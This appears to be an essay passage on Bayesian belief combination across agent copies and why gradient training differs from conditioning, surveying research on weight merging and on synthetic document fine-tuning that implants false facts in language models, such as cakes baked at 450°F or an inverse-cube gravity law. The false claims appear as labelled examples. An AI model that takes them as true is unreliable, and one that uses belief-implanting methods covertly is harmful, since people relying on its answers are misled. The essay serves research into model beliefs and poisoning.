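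### Two parts of one dataset

Suppose first that Alice and Bob are copies of a program that does condition on its data. Both start with the normal prior N(0,1) for an unknown number θ. Each measurement equals θ plus a normally distributed error with variance 1. Alice gets nine measurements that average 1, and Bob gets nine that average −1.

Calculations with normal distributions are easiest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1 and each measurement adds 1, so both copies end up with a precision of 10. Alice's posterior mean is (1 × 0 + 9 × 1)/10 = 0.9, and Bob's is −0.9.

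The two sets of measurements are conditionally independent given θ, so the product of the posteriors divided by the prior is the posterior for all eighteen measurements. Multiplying normal densities adds their precisions, and dividing subtracts them:

precision = 10 + 10 − 1 = 19

mean = [10 × 0.9 + 10 × (−0.9) − 1 × 0] / 19 = 0

A single program that had all eighteen measurements would reach the same answer. The answer is odd because its standard deviation is only 0.23, compared with 0.32 for each copy, even though it is centered on a value that has low probability under both copies' beliefs. The precision depends only on the number of measurements, so it would still have been 19 if the two averages had been equal.

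The support-intersection test doesn't detect a problem either, because both copies give every interval a positive probability. Comparing the measurements does reveal one. The difference between two averages of nine measurements has a standard error of √(1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.47. The averages are 2 apart, which is 4.2 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 45,000 tries.

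The copies may instead have been measuring two different numbers, each drawn separately from N(0,1). The two averages are about 1,400 times as probable on that assumption as they are if the copies were measuring the same number. Someone who was 99% sure that they were measuring the same number should now be only about 6% sure. Perhaps one instrument was badly calibrated, or somebody mixed up the files. The combined posterior is calculated correctly, but it assumes that both copies measured the same number, which is probably false.

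### Combining posteriors in practice

Statisticians use this arithmetic when a dataset is too large for one computer. *Asymptotically Exact, Embarrassingly Parallel MCMC* (2013) describes a method in which each of M computers gets part of the data and starts from the prior raised to the power 1/M. The product of their posteriors then contains the prior exactly once, so it doesn't have to be divided out. With two computers, the measurements above would give means of about 0.95 and −0.95 and precisions of 9.5, and the product again has mean 0 and precision 19. *Distributed Computation for Marginal Likelihood based Model Choice* (2019) gives the general rule for normal posteriors, in which the precisions add and the combined mean is the average of the means weighted by their precisions.

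Most models are too complicated for such formulas, so each computer draws random samples from its posterior. *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Non-Gaussian Posterior Distributions* (2015) describes consensus Monte Carlo, which averages one draw from each computer, weighting each draw by the precision of the posterior it came from. In the example, the average of two draws has the correct variance, (1/9.5 + 1/9.5)/4 = 1/19.

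The average is exact for normal distributions, but *Global consensus Monte Carlo* (2018) warns that it can be badly biased for others. Suppose the data depend only on the square of θ, so that 3 and −3 fit equally well. Each computer then finds peaks at 3 and −3. About half of the averaged draws combine draws from different peaks and land near 0, where neither computer found any probability.

The combination also becomes less reliable as the copies disagree more, because their distributions overlap less. Half of the combined probability in the example lies below zero, but fewer than 20 of 10,000 draws from Alice's distribution do, so any estimate of the product there depends on those few draws. If each copy had a hundred measurements, still averaging 1 and −1, zero would be ten standard deviations from each mean and no draw would come near it. The normal formula would still return a mean of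 0, but only by assuming a shape for the tails that could not be checked against the draws. If the tails were much fatter, the product would have two peaks, one near each copy's own estimate.

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay on many devices, such as phones. *Federated Learning via Posterior Averaging* (Al-Shedivat and Gillenwater, 2020) treats this as a problem of combining posteriors. Each device estimates the posterior for its own data and sends summary statistics to a server, which uses them to refine a shared estimate. The method generalises federated averaging, in which the server averages the devices' model weights.

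The extra statistics matter because an average of estimates ignores how much evidence supports each one. If Alice had 99 measurements averaging 1 and Bob still had nine averaging −1, their posterior means would be 0.99 and −0.9. The plain average of these is about 0.05, while the correct combined mean is 0.83. Weighting the average by the number of measurements nearly corrects the error when estimating a single quantity. In a neural network, though, different data inform different weights, so each weight would need its own precision.

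### Why training is not conditioning

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. They show it some text, then move each weight slightly in the direction that makes the text more probable. The result can depend on the order of the data, unlike the result of conditioning. Suppose a network has a single weight, an estimate of θ that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new measurement. If the measurements are 1 and then −1, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the reverse order it ends at 0.25. A Bayesian's posterior mean would be 0 in either order.

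Taking smaller steps as measurements accumulate would fix this. If the weight moved 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the nth measurement, it would always equal the posterior mean from the earlier example, and the step size would reflect how much evidence had come before. A trained network normally keeps only one value for each weight (a point estimate), with no record of how much evidence supports it. A few steps of later training can therefore undo what the network learned from much more data.

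Training on the same measurement again also changes the weight, as new evidence would. If the weight starts at 0 and repeatedly moves halfway towards a measurement of 1, it goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, whereas a Bayesian agent that conditions again on something it already knows keeps the same beliefs.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama language model on six sets of questions about people, one set after another, with the people's names replaced by invented ones. Using the model's internal activations, a simple classifier could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last about 90% of the time, including names it had not seen before. After the model was trained for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two copies trained on the same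 data in different orders would therefore probably end up in different states, although this result alone does not show that they would answer questions differently.

Further training can also override what a model learned earlier. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) paired well-known facts with plausible false versions, such as Marseille being the capital of France. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on mixtures of the two.

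| Share of training statements with the false answer | Share of responses with the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure for the whole range from 50% upwards, but its detailed results do not. The share of unclear responses mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the models did not become noticeably less decided. When every statement was false, preferences began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what a model reads in its original training. A Bayesian could also change its mind after enough contrary reports, but it would weigh them against everything it had learned before.

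Several results from earlier sections therefore stop being guarantees.

| If agents condition on one prior | After further training |
|---|---|
| The order of the data makes no difference, unless it carries information | The same data in another order can produce different weights |
| A possibility they have ruled out stays ruled out | Later documents can bring it back |
| Posteriors over a common prior combine by the product rule | Each copy has one set of weights and no posterior to multiply |
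| Gaps of 0.9 on a yes-or-no question occur at most 18% of the time | Training sets no such limit |
| Common knowledge of their opinions makes the opinions equal | The copies may stay apart |

If two trained copies contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but this no longer implies that one was trained on false data. Further training may instead have erased something one copy had learned earlier.

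The support-intersection test is not much help here either. If we treat a copy's weights as a belief about the best weights, each copy puts all its probability on a single point, so any two copies with different weights fail, even if they answer every question alike. If we use the probabilities of their answers instead, almost every pair passes, as with copies that have only read different inputs. The threshold version of the test can still detect a clash between trained copies, but the limit on how often such clashes should occur was derived for agents that update by conditioning.

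### Training copies on false facts

Researchers have deliberately changed models' beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted and another trains on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this for 24 claims, usually training a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each. They trained each copy on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One set of documents stated that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, and another that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

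Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly each copy held its claim. They first checked whether it used the claim in other work, for example by asking the baking copy to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the copies, either by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The copies held to most of the claims in both kinds of test, whereas models that had only been given a claim in a prompt often abandoned it when challenged. Having a trained Qwen model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

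Belief in claims that contradicted basic science was less robust. The gravity copy used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A copy can therefore seem to believe its claim in one test and reject it in another.

The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief inside a model. They trained a smaller Llama model on 20 false and 20 true claims, then searched its activations for a pattern that separated true statements from false ones. They could use the pattern to identify most of the false claims, but not those about events after the model's original training data ended, or three of the five about plausible but false earlier events. Identifying a claim this way did not necessarily show that the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents also differed in style from ordinary text.

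The training resembled conditioning in one respect. Less plausible claims needed more documents, though between 2,000 and 10,000 were usually enough to instill a claim. The probability that the model assigned to a false claim before training was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and found no difference in how well the copies learned the claim. For plausible claims, they could replace most of the 40,000 documents with repetitions of a smaller set. The copies learned the claim better when the documents were consistent with one another and stated it clearly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers a possible reason. Training rewards a model for predicting its data, and unrelated errors are hard to predict, so a model that sees contradictory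 answers tends to prefer the correct one. A coherent system of false answers would also be predictable, so training would not filter it out.

The clearest example of copies that contradict each other is in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents asserting a different false fact. They then translated each copy's internal activations into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the copy processed a response based on one of the facts. On average, these terms appeared for other false facts but not for the fact on which the copy had trained. This suggests that each copy treats its own fact as true and the other copies' facts as false, but the evidence is indirect because a different model wrote the responses that the copy would not have produced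 itself.

Training on a single fact also made the copies worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by having the copies complete sentences about whether something, such as Hogwarts, was real or fictional. Conditioning on an unrelated claim would not have changed the probability that Hogwarts is real.

Most of their paper is about a single model that treats any fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knows. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts, each preceded by the fact it was about. On simple questions about new facts, the share of responses that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. Copies of this model with different facts in their prompts could contradict each other despite having identical weights. When challenged, these copies gave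 up their facts more often than copies trained on one fact each. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, so the share may be lower than 86% for other kinds of fact.

A copy that passes tests like these may still not learn from later data as a believer would. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that contradicted an association the model already had. The model endorsed the new view when questioned and defended it in debate. But further training had the effects expected from the old association, and these effects were stronger than in models that had never seen the documents. When the documents created a new association instead of overriding an old one, later training had the effects expected from the new association. A Bayesian's present answers and its response to new evidence would not split in this way,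 because the same probabilities determine both.

Copies can also diverge without training on documents that assert facts. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political views changed less on questions less closely related to the training, but the training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that a model can acquire a belief from examples of how somebody who held it would react. It also found that, in six of ten models, the belief chosen most often before training depended on the setting of the question. Some apparent differences between copies could therefore come from how researchers ask the questions.

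### Why contradictory copies do not refute the theorem

The theorem behind the support-intersection test applies only to agents who share a prior and condition correctly on true data. Copies trained on invented documents start from the same weights, but the documents' claims are false and training isn't Bayesian conditioning, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

We can describe the same data truthfully by saying that 40,000 documents state that cakes bake at 450°F, which is a fact regardless of who wrote them or why. A Bayesian who conditioned on this fact would have to consider how probable the documents would be if the claim were false. Suppose the odds against the claim start at 10,000 to 1, and there is a 1% probability that somebody would fabricate the whole collection if the claim were false. The documents can then reduce the odds against it by a factor of at most 100, to 100 to 1.

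If the reader instead treats all 40,000 documents as independent evidence, and each multiplies the odds by only 1.01, together they multiply the odds by 1.01⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷³. Training seems closer to this second calculation. The apparent credibility of the sources made no difference, and telling the copies that their training data were false had little effect.

If Alice and Bob had trained on opposite collections but modelled the documents' unreliability correctly, each would leave some probability for the other's answer. They could settle the matter by comparing what they had read and who wrote it. A trained copy usually cannot do this, because its weights do not include a list of its documents. If its developers kept the original weights and both collections, they can compare the documents, discard any they no longer trust, and train a new copy on the rest. The developers have to remove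 those documents themselves, since in Churina and colleagues' mixtures the models' answers largely followed how often each version appeared.

### Merging the weights

Retraining can be expensive, so developers sometimes merge the copies' weights instead. In the simplest method, they average the copies' changes from the original weights and add the result to the original. Many experiments do this with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that store the changes while the original weights stay fixed. The result resembles a plain average of Alice's and Bob's estimates of θ, which ignores their precisions and so ignores how much evidence each has.

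Merging tends to keep what the copies have in common and lose what only one of them has learned. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) tested this with shortcuts, misleading cues that the researchers planted in the training data. As they moved gradually from one model's weights to another's, skill at the task survived and shortcuts that both models had learned mostly remained, but a shortcut that only one had learned disappeared along the way. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Losing what isn't shared is useful for removing bad habits, but agents with different evidence need to keep it. When Alice had found box c empty and Bob had found box a empty, the answer depended on those two facts, each known to only one of them.

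How well a fact survives merging seems to depend on what the original model knew. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (*Will it Merge?*, 2026) took 824 questions that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong and trained a separate adapter for each on an encyclopedia article. In 639 cases, the model then chose the right answer from eight options. They merged each of these 639 adapters with random sets of others and measured how often its correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the original model had given the right answer nearly as much probability as the wrong one it chose. The most robust corrections survived almost regardless of which other adapters were in the merge.

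These adapters corrected different facts and did not contradict one another. If the pattern also holds for contradictions, a merged copy would tend to keep whichever answer was more plausible under the original model, even if the copy with the other answer was trained on better evidence. The choice of merging method may make little difference. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) merged adapters trained on five separate documents in four different ways. All four worked poorly and scored within about one percentage point of each other, which the paper attributes to combining independently trained adapters by any method.

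Facts that matter only in combination are even harder to merge. Suppose one adapter has learned who wrote a certain book and another has learned where that person was born. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025) argues that adding the two adapters together does not let the model work out where the book's author was born. The sum produces a mixture of the two adapters' answers instead of a chain of reasoning from one to the other. If the model had both facts in its prompt, it could at least try to reason from them.

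Merging two copies may also seem to reconcile their beliefs because the merged model has moved back towards the original. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models keep more of the original model's general knowledge, probably because the merging methods keep their weights close to the original's. When two copies have learned opposite things, merging would partly restore the ignorance they started with, much as averaging 0.9 and −0.9 returns the prior mean of 0.

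None of these experiments merges copies that have learned opposite answers to the same question. In this field, "knowledge conflict" doesn't always mean that models make contradictory claims. In *CAT Merging* (2025), it means that adding one copy's changes makes another perform worse at its task. *InfiGFusion* (2025) discusses contradictory claims, but it trains one model to imitate the outputs of several others instead of averaging weights. It warns that when the source models contradict each other, the combined model can produce coherent but false text. Preliminary attempts to choose between the sources, including by how uncertain each one was, brought only marginal gains.

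Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would choose questions where the original model assigns two answers about equal probability, then train one copy on documents supporting the first answer and another on the same number supporting the second. They would then merge the two copies. Because the evidence for the two answers would be equal, any confidence the merged model had in either one would come from some accident of training.
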